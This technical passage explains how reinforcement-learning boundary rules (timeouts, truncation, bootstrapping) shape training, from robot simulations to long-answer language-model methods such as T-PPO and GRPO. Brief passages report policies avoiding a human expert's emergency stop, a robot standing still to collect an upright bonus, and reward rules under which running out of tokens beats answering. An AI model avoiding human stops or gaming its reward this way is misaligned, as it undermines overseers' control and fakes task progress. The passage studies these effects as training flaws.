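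In another small task, the best action depends on how much time is left. A car is stuck behind a slow queue, and its only reward is for reaching an exit nine places ahead. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run. One place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better. From the same place with plenty of time, waiting is almost certain to succeed, whereas repeated overtaking succeeds only 89% of the time. PPO learned to choose according to the time left when it was given that time as an input. Without it, PPO could only learn a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position.

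The clock also helped on many of the 19 standard control tasks in the paper, most of which had a limit of 1,000 steps. The agent without a clock often kept up at first and then levelled off. As it got better, it fell less and ran into the time limit more often, so its critic received more contradictory targets. At $\gamma = 1$ the contradictions were larger and training often diverged. On Hopper, the agent without a clock learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

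### Old timeouts in a replay buffer

Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. This makes a wrong boundary rule more harmful, because the wrong targets stay in the buffer after the agent has changed.

Pardo and colleagues compare bootstrapping at timeouts with treating timeouts as terminations, using a gridworld from earlier work by Zhang and Sutton. The start and the goal are fixed, each step gives a reward of −1, and a rollout stops after 200 steps. The agent uses tabular Q-learning, takes a random action 10% of the time, and starts with every value at zero. (The task has no discount according to the text, but the figure caption gives $\gamma = 0.99$.) Results were averaged over 30 seeds. When timeouts counted as terminations, performance got worse quickly as the replay buffer grew. With bootstrapping, learning was much faster and buffer size made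 almost no difference.

The paper's explanation is that timeouts depend on how the agent behaves, so stored timeouts become out of date when its behaviour changes. The direction of the error probably matters too. Without a discount, a cell 40 steps from the goal should have a value of −40. If a rollout times out there, the stored step gives a target of −1, as if the cell were right next to the goal. Early in training, the agent times out constantly and fills the buffer with such steps, and a larger buffer keeps them for longer.

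### Later tests on simulated robots

The 2018 experiments used one version of PPO and fairly simple simulated bodies. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the comparison in a different physics simulator with TD3, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. They cut rollouts off at 1,000 steps and averaged ten runs for each curve. Bootstrapping at the limit improved the results significantly, most of all for the four-legged robot Ant and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. These robots reach the time limit more often than the others, and HalfCheetah can't end a rollout by falling.

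The size of the effect is a little surprising. If only one step in 1,000 is a timeout, the extra discount shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 91, which shouldn't matter much. A possible reason is that the wrong targets, though rare, are far from the correct values. The best Ant policies in the paper earned about 3,400 over a test, or 3.4 per step, so the correct value of a typical state at $\gamma = 0.99$ is around 340. Counting a timeout as a termination gives a target of about 3. The network has to fit both numbers for states that look the same, and large errors influence its training disproportionately.

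Researchers now often train robots in thousands of simulations at once, with very short rollouts. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, used 8,192 simulated robots and collected 24 steps from each between updates, just under half a second of movement. They wanted to know why Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another algorithm with a replay buffer, does worse than PPO in this setting. One cause they identify is that SAC's critic receives biased targets when the code counts timeouts as failures.

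Their corrected code keeps bootstrapping after a timeout, using the robot's state just before the reset, which the simulator does not provide by default. PPO can calculate the value of that state once, because it discards the data after the update. SAC might use the same step much later, when both the critic and the policy have changed, so the corrected version stores the state and recalculates its value each time.

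With the timeout correction and three other changes, SAC matched PPO on seven legged robots and did better than PPO on the humanoid ones, although it took longer to run. The other three changes concern the limits on the robot's movements, the amount of random movement at the start, and the number of observed rewards in each target. The paper tests all four together, so we don't know how much the timeout correction contributed.

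*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) compared two ways of collecting more data per update, adding simulations and making the rollouts longer. Adding simulations gave higher rewards in most cases when the method also kept the robots within a safety limit. The comparison doesn't vary the boundary rule, so it is only evidence that short rollouts can work well. The experiments from 2018 and 2020 still isolate the effect of the rule best.

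### Falls and emergency stops

The same choice arises when a rollout ends for a reason other than a time limit. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots with no time limit, returning them to a starting position with a penalty of 10 whenever they fell. In one version the agent maximized reward only up to the fall, while in the other the reset counted as an ordinary step and the agent also maximized the reward after it.

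These two rules put a very different price on falling. Suppose a robot earns 8 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that its future is worth about 800. If the fall is the end, the robot loses the 10 and all of the 800. If the run continues after a reset, it loses the 10 and whatever it costs to get going again. The humanoid robot trained with SAC behaved accordingly in tests of 10,000 steps:

| What counted in training | Falls per test | Average reward per step |
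|---|---|---|
| Reward up to the fall | 1.4 | 6.16 |
| Reward after the fall as well | 163.5 | 8.01 |

The pattern was similar but less extreme elsewhere. In 16 of 20 combinations of robot and algorithm, the agent trained on reward after the fall had the higher average reward, although some differences were small. That agent usually fell more often.

The humanoid could stay upright without the lower reward that the careful humanoid earned. In a follow-up experiment, Wan and colleagues kept the reward after the fall but raised the penalty from 1 to 100. Falls dropped from 215 to about 2 per test, and the reward per step, excluding the penalty, hardly changed (7.64 and 7.61). A designer can therefore use a penalty to prevent falls without removing what happens after a fall from the critic's estimate.

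In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the rollout ends when a human expert presses an emergency stop. The method adjusts an existing policy with an additional reward and is designed to keep it close to its old behaviour. The experiment isolated the effect of the boundary rule by setting the additional reward to zero throughout and counting each stop as a termination. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, and it succeeded at its task much less often.

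The policy learned to avoid the expert, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. A stopped run can't collect the remaining terms in the objective, so ending the run acted as a large penalty. The paper fixes this by counting the stop as a truncation and continuing to use the next state's value. This is the clearest case among the recent studies of an unwanted behaviour produced by the boundary rule alone, which here set the value after the stop to zero.

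### How software handles the end of a rollout

A researcher may never choose a boundary rule deliberately, because the library's code already contains one. In Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, every step returned a single flag called `done`, which meant only that the environment needed a reset. The reason the episode ended was in a separate field that many programmers didn't know about. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a form of Q-learning with a neural network) and found that only one handled timeouts correctly.

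Version 0.26 of Gym replaced the flag with two, `terminated` and `truncated`, and Gymnasium kept them. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* shows the resulting change to the target:

| Version | One-step target |
|---|---|
| Old | reward + (1 − done) × γ × next value |
| New | reward + (1 − terminated) × γ × next value |

The developers replaced `done` with two flags because old programs would have ignored any extra information hidden inside `done` and kept running without errors. With two flags, old code stops working and its owner has to look at it.

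This doesn't guarantee that the owner fixes the problem. The migration guide itself offers a simple option that sets `done` to "terminated or truncated", and a better one that treats them separately. The simple option is fine for deciding when to reset, but a program that also uses it in the target repeats the old mistake.

A user of CleanRL, a library of compact reinforcement-learning programs, reported in an issue on its code repository that the PPO program for continuous actions combined the two flags with "or", so that it used no value estimate after a timeout. The user asked if this was deliberate, perhaps because running out of time counts as failure in some tasks, and pointed out that Stable-Baselines3, another popular library, does it differently. The issue concerns one version of the file, and the code may have changed since, but in that version, training with a time limit treated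 the value after every timeout as zero.

Even a program with the right flag can use the wrong state. Software that runs many environments in parallel usually resets each one automatically, and Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three ways in which Gymnasium can do this:

| Reset mode | What the program receives when a rollout ends | What it has to take care of |
|---|---|---|
| Next step (the default) | The true last state, with the reset on the following call | Leaving out the false step from the old episode to the new one |
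| Same step | The first state of the next episode | Fetching the true last state from a separate field |
| Disabled | The true last state | Resetting the environment itself |

In same-step mode, a program can mistakenly bootstrap from the next episode's starting state, as in the Last Moment problem. A Hopper at the time limit would then get the value of a robot standing upright, whether it was balanced or about to hit the ground, so training would not encourage it to land well.

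Towers also notes that several add-ons in Gymnasium 1.1 didn't support this mode. They transform the states that a program receives in the normal way, for example by rescaling them, but would have left the state in the separate field unchanged. The critic would then have had to estimate the value of a state whose units differed from those in its training data.

When PPO updates in the middle of an episode, the stored data stop but the environment doesn't. *rl-triton* treats this as a third kind of boundary when it computes GAE:

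| Boundary | Value after the last step | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Zero | Adding an estimate for a future that can't happen |
| Truncation | The value of the true last state, which the program has to supply | Using the next stored value, which belongs to another episode |
| End of the stored data, episode continues | The value of the state just after the data | Counting that value twice |

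In all three cases the sum of one-step errors stops at the boundary. The double counting in the last row happens if a program includes the predicted value in the final one-step error and also starts the sum with it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the prediction would enter the last advantage with a weight of 1.93 instead of 0.99. According to the paper, such mistakes produce finite, plausible numbers and pass tests that only check for invalid ones. The library therefore compares its results with those of a separate, slower program.

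### States the critic hasn't learned about

Rollouts here also need varied starting states, as the one-step rollouts in the two-state problem did. In the gridworld, each rollout began in a random cell, so some of them reached the 50.

Reda and colleagues measured how badly policies do in unfamiliar positions. They trained some robots from nearly identical starting poses and others from a wider range, then tested both groups from the wider range. The second column gives the width of that range as a fraction of what the joints allow.

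| Robot | Range of starting poses in the test | Reward, trained on the same range | Reward, trained on a narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |

These scores measure the policies rather than the critics, but both networks learned from the same limited experience. However, training from a wide range of poses was generally slower. HalfCheetah did no worse with narrow training, probably because it is stable and settles into similar positions wherever it starts.

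Even with thousands of robots training in parallel, the data can lack variety. If all the simulations reset at the same moment, a short rollout shows every robot at the same stage of its task. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spread the resets out over time. Adding simulations then kept shortening the time to reach a 70% success rate, even beyond 6,000 simulations, whereas with synchronized resets it eventually stopped helping.

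Wan and colleagues found that removing resets altogether also caused problems, since agents could get stuck in a small set of poor states or drift into ever stranger ones. Occasional random resets considerably improved SAC's results on the harder tasks, in one case more than tenfold relative to a random policy.

A neural network will also give a value to states it knows little about, based on what they resemble. In data from robots that handle objects, *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* found that bootstrapping on timed-out runs gave better estimates for policies that often recover from their mistakes, because many of those runs would have succeeded with more time. But it also raised the estimates for some runs that were making no progress, because their states resembled states from successful runs.

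Raising the discount to extend the horizon also makes the critic's task harder. When Wan and colleagues increased $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 for the humanoid with resets, its reward relative to a random policy fell by 42% with PPO and by 75% with the worst-affected algorithm. At a reward of 8 per step, this change in $\gamma$ raises the typical value from 800 to 8,000. The differences between good and bad states may still be small, and the network's errors in estimating the large value common to all states can hide them. Subtracting the average reward first made the drop in reward smaller but didn't eliminate it.

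These experiments show that the value after the cutoff changed the training signal and, through it, the behaviour, but they don't show that the Hopper's policy represents staying upright forever as a goal. In PPO, the critic predicts what follows step 200, and it has no role in choosing actions once training is over. The policy maps the robot's current position and speed to forces on its joints, and a good set of reflexes could keep it hopping for two hours without any forecast. Telling reflexes from a goal would require a different experiment, such as changing what happens after a landing and checking whether the trained policy adapts without further training.

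## Truncated PPO: a language model updated before it has finished its answer

A language model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers a hard mathematics problem. Ordinary PPO training waits until every answer in the batch is complete, so much of the hardware sits idle while the few longest answers finish. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which generating the answers takes between about 70% and more than 90% of the time in a training step.

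*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces T-PPO, a method from ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of the Chinese company ByteDance. T-PPO shortens the wait by training the model on answers it has not finished. An unfinished answer has no reward yet, so the model's update from it has to rely entirely on the critic's predictions.

### An answer written in three parts

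Fan and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The reward is 1 if the answer contains the correct final result and 0 otherwise, and it arrives only at the last token. In each training step, the model writes at most 8,000 new tokens per answer, and a complete answer can have up to 24,000. The algorithm immediately updates the policy on the new tokens. In the next step, the model resumes each unfinished answer where it stopped and starts new problems in place of the finished ones.

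An answer of 20,000 tokens therefore takes three training steps:

| Training step | New tokens | What the policy's update uses | What the critic learns from this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8,000 | The critic's predictions | Nothing yet |
| 2 | 8,001 to 16,000 | The critic's predictions | Nothing yet |
| 3 | 16,001 to 20,000 | The critic's predictions and the reward | The final reward, as the target for all 20,000 tokens |

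The policy trains on each token only once, so the answer's own reward never affects the updates made on its first 16,000 tokens. If the answer is wrong, the critic trains on that result in the third step, and its new predictions can affect only what the model writes afterwards.

In *rl-triton*'s terms, the cut is the end of the stored data in an episode that continues. The predicted continuation does happen, whereas a Hopper that the experimenter stops at step 200 never goes on to fall. However, a slightly different model writes the continuation, because training has changed the policy in the meantime. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains language-model agents with a critic, warns that mixing model versions within one rollout in this way can make training less stable.

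A system can resume an unfinished answer without bootstrapping. The training system in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) also pauses and resumes long rollouts, but it doesn't treat the unfinished part as eligible for training just because the rollout was interrupted.

### The value after the last token

T-PPO calculates advantages with a formula that the paper calls extended GAE. For a window that stops after $l$ tokens, it is the usual sum of one-step errors, ending at the cut:

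$$\hat A_t = \sum_{j=t}^{l-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\delta_j.$$

The last error requires $V(s_l)$, the value of the text including the last new token. Fan and colleagues assume that a single token doesn't change the value significantly, and set $V(s_l) = V(s_{l-1})$. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward yet, the last error is then

$$\delta_{l-1} = 0 + V(s_{l-1}) - V(s_{l-1}) = 0.$$

The last token gets an advantage of zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The token before it gets $V(s_{l-1}) - V(s_{l-2})$, the change in the critic's prediction that followed it. The critic's last available prediction therefore still affects the advantages of earlier tokens.

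The critic could evaluate $s_l$ directly, although the paper describes it as a state that the model has not generated yet. A state here is just the text so far, which is complete as soon as the model has chosen its last token. The assumption seems to be a convenience that loses one token's worth of credit.

In the earlier examples, this shortcut would have been a serious mistake. On the last step before the line, full throttle and braking would both get the value of the state before the action, so throttle would again score higher, 10 metres to 8. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that jumps on the last step would get the value of A instead of B, and would learn to jump. The shortcut works only if the last action has little effect on what follows. This is usually true of one token among 8,000, but a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

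Using zero as the value after the cut would do more damage. If the critic's last prediction is 0.6, the last error would be −0.6, as if the answer had just failed. Training would then discourage the final stretch of every promising answer that reached 8,000 tokens.

### How far credit travels when λ is 0.95

Fan and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$, so a consequence doesn't lose value with distance. But they set $\lambda$ to 0.95, which means that each later error has 5% less weight than the one before it. Suppose the model has a good idea at token 3,000 and the critic's prediction of success rises there by 0.3, with no other changes nearby:

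| Token | Distance to the rise | Weight | Credit from the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2,980 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 2,950 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

For the first token of a window, an error at the cut would have a weight of about $10^{-178}$.

Written in terms of predictions instead of errors, the advantage of a token far from the cut is

$$\hat A_t \approx (1-\lambda)\big[V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V(s_{t+2}) + \lambda^2 V(s_{t+3}) + \dots\big] - V(s_t).$$

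This is a weighted average of the critic's predictions after the token, mostly over the next few dozen tokens, minus its prediction before the token. Training makes a token more likely if the critic's estimate of the chance of success goes up soon afterwards.

Close to the cut there are fewer predictions to average, and the last one gets the leftover weight. For a token ten places before the cut, the last prediction has about two thirds of the weight. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) calls this effect "tail-mass collapse" and proposes a different estimator for finite rollouts. This effect may be why Fan and colleagues say that the advantages of the newest tokens can have high variance, and that one can leave these tokens out of the policy's update.

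Anything beyond the cut would have had a weight above 1% only for about the last 90 tokens of a window. In the 20,000-token answer, with its two cuts, that is 180 tokens, or less than 1% of the answer. Even if the model had finished the answer in one go, the final reward would have directly affected only about the last 90 tokens. Cutting the answer does so little harm because the other tokens get their credit from the critic in either case, so PPO with the same $\lambda$ would have given them nearly the same advantages on complete answers.

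A distant result therefore affects most tokens through the critic's predictions along the way, and rarely through the value at the cut. If the idea at token 3,000 tends to lead to a correct result 15,000 tokens later, and the critic has learned this from other answers, its prediction rises at token 3,000 and the model gets credit immediately. If the critic has not learned this, the model gets no credit for the idea, even if this answer turns out to be correct.

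### Why errors in the critic harm long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, another ByteDance Seed paper, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when these predictions are wrong. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer.) They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with standard PPO and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. The model's answers became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of the problems. With two corrections to the critic, it solved 41.9%.

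One correction concerns the critic's starting weights, which developers often take from a reward model, a network that scores complete responses. This network tends to give the beginning of a text a low score because the text is incomplete, and the score rises as the text gets longer. In the GAE sum, every rise counts as a positive error, as if the latest token had improved the answer. Yuan and colleagues found that this inflated the advantages of earlier tokens more than those of later ones. They conclude that training then favoured early tokens and so shortened the answers. When they first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy, the collapse disappeared.

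This bias could be even more harmful in an unfinished window, which has no reward to counteract it and where the only signal is the change in the critic's predictions. T-PPO also starts its critic from a reward model, and the paper doesn't mention training the critic in advance.

The other correction is to the critic's targets. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's weight in the target shrinks with distance from the end, as it does in the advantage. The target for a token 1,000 places before the end consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions, so a wrong value can persist for a long time. Yuan and colleagues therefore use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, which makes every token's target equal to the final reward, and keep a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) included this split in a larger method, *VAPO*, and their score fell from 60 to 33 without it.

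For the policy itself, $\lambda = 1$ was a poor choice in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues:

| $\lambda$ for the policy | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

At $\lambda = 1$, every token gets credit for the actual result, but that credit includes the noise from the thousands of tokens in between. A well-trained critic with a short span apparently gives the policy a more useful signal.

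Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use any value function without additional bias. This is true of the baseline, $V(s_t)$, because it doesn't depend on the next token. But when $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's predictions also stand in for the result, and errors in them bias the update, as in their own experiment with the badly initialized critic.

### What finished answers teach the critic

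Fan and colleagues adopt the same split and train the critic only on finished answers, because an unfinished answer has no observed result to serve as a target. As a result, when an answer takes three steps to finish, the critic trains on it only after the policy has trained on most of it.

The delay could also distort the critic at the start of training. In the first step, only answers of up to 8,000 tokens can finish, and long answers are more often wrong, so the critic would overestimate the value of the opening of an answer that will run long. This error should go away as longer answers finish, but it could return whenever the typical length changes quickly.

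With these targets, the critic learns to predict the probability that an answer will end up correct. The update to the first token can therefore take account of a result up to 24,000 tokens away, although the model has written only 8,000 tokens when the update happens. That result is not discounted, so the effective horizon is three times as long as the window.

The critic's estimates have a firmer basis here than in the gridworld, where values spread from cell to cell through a chain of estimates. The predictions T-PPO's critic makes about the end of an answer come from complete answers whose results the algorithm has observed. Its targets don't include anything that happens after the answer, such as the user's next question, so bootstrapping at the 8,000-token cut doesn't extend the horizon past the end of the answer.

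The paper doesn't specify what happens when an answer reaches 24,000 tokens. Its reward rule gives 0 to any answer that doesn't contain the correct result, so an answer still unfinished at the limit presumably counts as a failure. The critic would then learn to lower its prediction for long answers that haven't neared a result, and training would encourage the model to finish before the limit. If the algorithm instead discarded these answers, the critic would learn nothing from them.

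### Whether a critic can judge half an answer

T-PPO needs a critic that can detect when an answer gets better or worse partway through, which is harder than predicting how it will end. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model whose critic had also learned from final results with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. They cut answers off at various lengths and checked whether the critic gave higher values to those that turned out to be correct.

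Among answers pooled from different problems, the critic ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96% of the time after only 256 tokens, mostly because it recognized which problems were hard. Among different attempts at the same problem, its accuracy began close to chance and rose to 60% after 1,024 tokens and 84% after 4,096.

The second comparison matters more for the policy. The difficulty of the problem is the same before and after every token, so it cancels out when GAE subtracts one prediction from the next. What remains early in an answer is a weak signal. Some of this is unavoidable, since two attempts may really have the same chance of success after 256 tokens. But *TPPO* (2026) also reports that standard PPO critics fail to track how the value changes along an answer. (This paper's method, Tracking-Value PPO, is different from T-PPO despite the name.)

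### Results on AIME 2024

The published results are stronger evidence about speed than about the boundary rule. T-PPO scored 61.88% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The paper's comparison table lists 60 for VAPO, 52 for PPO-EWMA (a version of PPO that generates answers and trains in parallel), and 50 for DAPO (a method without a critic). AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so T-PPO's lead over VAPO is little more than half a problem.

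Fan and colleagues report that T-PPO trains up to 2.5 times as fast, matching PPO with 20,000-token answers in 60% less time. They estimate that dividing a 24,000-token maximum into 8,000-token windows should make training about three times as fast, so the measured gain is plausible. T-PPO also needed fewer training steps than PPO-EWMA (6,720 against 11,200), and each step took about the same time. Its answers didn't shrink, and ended up longer than those from ordinary PPO.

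These results come from one model and one benchmark. The paper doesn't test its assumption about the last token against using zero or the critic's actual estimate. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the choice directly affects so few tokens that a good score can't show that the assumption is right. VAPO moves $\lambda$ closer to 1 for longer answers. T-PPO couldn't copy this directly because the final length of an unfinished answer is unknown.

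### Later methods that lean on predictions

Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, changed where the fading happens. They divide each answer into segments, starting a new one wherever the model chose a token to which it had given a probability below 0.2. Such tokens often mark a new step in the reasoning. The factor $\lambda$ applies only at these boundaries, so credit doesn't fade within a segment:

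$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t\,\hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if the next token starts a segment} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On four mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% with this method and 38.9% with the best version of PPO. Gong and colleagues also estimated the true advantages by sampling 32 continuations from each end of a stretch of text. The method's estimates correlated with these values more closely than ordinary GAE's did at any $\lambda$ they tried. They prove that longer segments tighten a bound on the bias, but the proof assumes evenly spaced boundaries, which didn't improve learning in their preliminary experiments. Boundary placement apparently matters more than the theorem implies.

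These experiments used answers of up to 8,192 tokens and did not continue them in later steps. Gong and colleagues consider T-PPO compatible with their approach but don't test the two together. Combining them would make the value at the cut much more important. If one token in 50 started a new segment and $\lambda$ were 0.95, an error at the cut would keep a weight above 1% for about 4,500 tokens, over half of T-PPO's window. Gong and colleagues' proof also relies on the last value being exact, which it is at the end of an answer but not at a cut.

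The value estimate at a cut also has more weight when the algorithm treats a whole response as one action. *T2SPO* (2026) does this in a version of PPO for language-model agents that act over many turns. It sets the next value to zero after a true ending and to the critic's estimate after a truncation. Because $\lambda$ applies once per turn, an error 20 turns later would still have a weight of 0.36 at $\lambda = 0.95$, however many tokens those turns contain.

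Li and colleagues went furthest, replacing the reward with the critic's prediction at the last token, whether or not the answer is finished. They first trained the critic on about 560,000 answers with known results and then froze it. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the prediction, corrected for length, is above about 0.52, and 0 otherwise. They use $\lambda = 1$, so the prediction at the cut has full weight for every token. The model never resumes the unfinished answers.

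With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the answers in each batch were unfinished. The model still averaged 47.6% on two mathematics tests that allowed 12,288 tokens. PPO with real results and the same training limit averaged 46.6% and took 24% more computing time. With a limit of 5,120 tokens, PPO averaged 48.3%.

The frozen critic gave longer answers lower values even when the result was the same. When Li and colleagues used its uncorrected prediction as the reward, the model's answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps. The critic also failed when the limit was very short. At 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% of answers finished, and test accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1% during training, although the model was solving more problems within the limit. This run also used the uncorrected prediction, so the short limit may not be the only cause. T-PPO has some protection against both problems because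 its critic keeps learning from real results.

A more direct safeguard is to continue some of the answers and check how they turn out. *ESPO* (2026), a version of PPO that stops some answers early, measures its mistakes by continuing these answers to the end and counting how many would have been correct. *FOCUS* (2026) uses continuations during training. At selected points in a rollout, the model writes several continuations, and their results are combined with the critic's prediction to get a better estimate. The critic then trains on these results, but at points without continuations, the estimate is still the critic's own prediction.

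## GRPO at a length limit: what a method without a critic can do

GRPO has no critic, so when a limit cuts off an answer, it has no estimate of the reward that the rest would have earned. It compares the answers in a group by their scores, so every answer needs one, but an unfinished answer usually has none yet. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents over many turns, notes that the result of a rollout may be unavailable until the interaction ends. Developers therefore need a separate rule for rollouts that reach a limit.

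A single training run can have several such limits. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training agents on a mixture of tasks, with eight rollouts per task. In the first stage, a rollout on a software-engineering task was limited to 128,000 tokens, 150 steps and one hour. For another group of tasks, the developers halved the token limit during training and lowered the step limit from 150 to 50.

### One group of eight answers

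Suppose a model writes eight answers to one problem. Three are correct and score 1, three are wrong and score 0, and two reach the token limit without a result. The advantages depend on what the developers do with those two:

| Rule for the two unfinished answers | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Add a length penalty | +1.22 | −0.41 | −1.22 |
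| Leave them out of the loss, but count their zeros in the group average | +1.29 | −0.77 | No update |
| Leave them out of both | +1 | −1 | No update |
| Resume them later (one turns out correct, one wrong) | +1 | −1 | +1 and −1 |
| Have a grader score them (0.8 and 0.2) | +1.09 | −1.09 | +0.65 and −0.65 |

Only the grader forecasts what would follow the cutoff. The other rules use a fixed number, ignore the unfinished answers or wait for the real result.

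### Counting an unfinished answer as a failure

If unfinished answers score zero, the group's mean reward is 0.375 and its standard deviation is about 0.48. An answer cut off one line before the correct result then gets the same advantage, −0.77, as one that was making no progress. Training pushes the model to finish within the limit, whether or not the reasoning was good.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, states that truncated answers receive a punitive score by default. It warns that this can penalize sound reasoning just for its length and give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid.

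With this rule, the effective horizon ends at the cutoff. GRPO never bootstraps, so value from beyond the limit can't reach earlier steps the way it did in the three-step gridworld. If an answer needs 25,000 tokens to reach a correct result and the limit is 20,480, that result can't raise the advantage of any token in the answer.

Giving an unfinished answer a score of zero treats it as a failure only if wrong answers also score zero. *DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the two unfinished answers scored 0 under this scheme, their advantage would be 0, compared with +1.15 for the correct answers and −1.15 for the wrong ones. A model that had not found the solution would then do better to run out of tokens than to guess.

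How the code averages the loss over tokens or turns also affects how strongly training discourages unfinished answers. The original GRPO averages the loss within each answer first, so an unfinished answer of 20,000 tokens has no more total weight than a wrong one of 2,000. *DAPO* gives every token the same weight, partly because the original averaging didn't effectively penalize gibberish and repetition in very long answers.

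The same issue comes up with agents when the code makes each turn a separate training example. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* gives the example of a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure on the same task. If the three correct rollouts in the group of eight had 14 turns each and the two unfinished ones had 50 each, the update would contain 42 turns with an advantage of +1.29 and 100 with −0.77, so the unfinished rollouts would have more total weight than the correct ones.

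A graded penalty makes the limit less abrupt. The version in *DAPO*, called Soft Overlong Punishment, adds the following term to the score of an answer with $n$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le 16{,}384 \\ (16{,}384 - n)/4{,}096 & 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & n > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

An answer that stops at the 20,480-token maximum without a result gets −1 for being wrong and another −1 for its length. The group's scores are 1 for each correct answer, −1 for each wrong one and −2 for each unfinished one, which gives the advantages in the table. The length penalty also applies to correct answers. If one of the three correct answers had 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, it would score 0.5 and its advantage would be +0.92, while the two shorter ones would get +1.35.

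A length penalty can also reward wrong answers for being short. Suppose six answers are wrong and two are unfinished. Without the penalty, all eight score the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.58 and the unfinished ones −1.73, so training encourages the model to finish a wrong answer within the limit. The full method in *DAPO* avoids this problem by discarding groups that contain no correct answer.

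*Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model intended to control robots, shows how such a penalty interacts with the limit. The model was trained with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and a reward for staying within a token budget. Answers became shorter in all three versions. The 4,000-token version did substantially worse on complex reasoning, and the 16,000-token version did best. The developers didn't raise the limit further because the budget reward would then no longer have kept answers short.

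None of these penalties contains a forecast. They depend on the number of tokens, so two equally long unfinished answers get the same penalty, even if one was about to succeed.

### Leaving unfinished answers out of the update

Developers can also avoid judging unfinished answers by giving their tokens no weight in the loss. *DAPO* calls this overlong filtering. Adding it to ordinary GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36. The score later rose from 38 to 41 when the soft penalty was added to a setup that already included the filter and another change. If the filter stayed on, the penalty would have acted mainly on answers that finished within the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

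Recent systems for agents use the same idea. *Video-o3* (2026), on a model that searches long videos for clues, multiplies the advantage by 0 if the model exceeds its limit on turns or context length. The stated purpose is to avoid penalizing the model for using too many turns. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), on an agent that does research with search tools, excludes rollouts that lack a valid answer only because they hit a limit, which according to the paper keeps them from destabilizing training.

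In both systems, the unfinished rollouts still count in the group average, which leaves some pressure to finish. In the group of eight, the six finished answers have an average advantage of +0.26. Under zero scoring, the unfinished ones get −0.77, a gap of 1.03. With the mask, they get no update, so the gap is 0.26 and the pressure to finish is about a quarter as strong.

If the code also leaves unfinished answers out of the average, the advantages of the finished ones average zero and this pressure is gone. But a wrong answer gets −1 while an unfinished one gets no update, so when the model can't find the solution, training favors writing until the limit over giving a wrong answer.

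The answers that remain in the update are also not a representative sample of what the model writes. Suppose the model uses two methods equally often. The short one always finishes and is correct half the time. The long one finishes within the limit one time in five, but is correct 90% of the time when it does. Five out of six of the remaining answers then use the short method.

This doesn't necessarily push the model towards the short method. The next table gives the average advantage per attempt in a large group, before division by the standard deviation. Attempts that the code leaves out count as zero.

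| Rule | Short method | Long method | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score unfinished answers zero | +0.16 | −0.16 | Short |
| Leave them out of the loss only | +0.16 | +0.11 | Short, by a little |
| Leave them out of the average too | −0.07 | +0.07 | Long |

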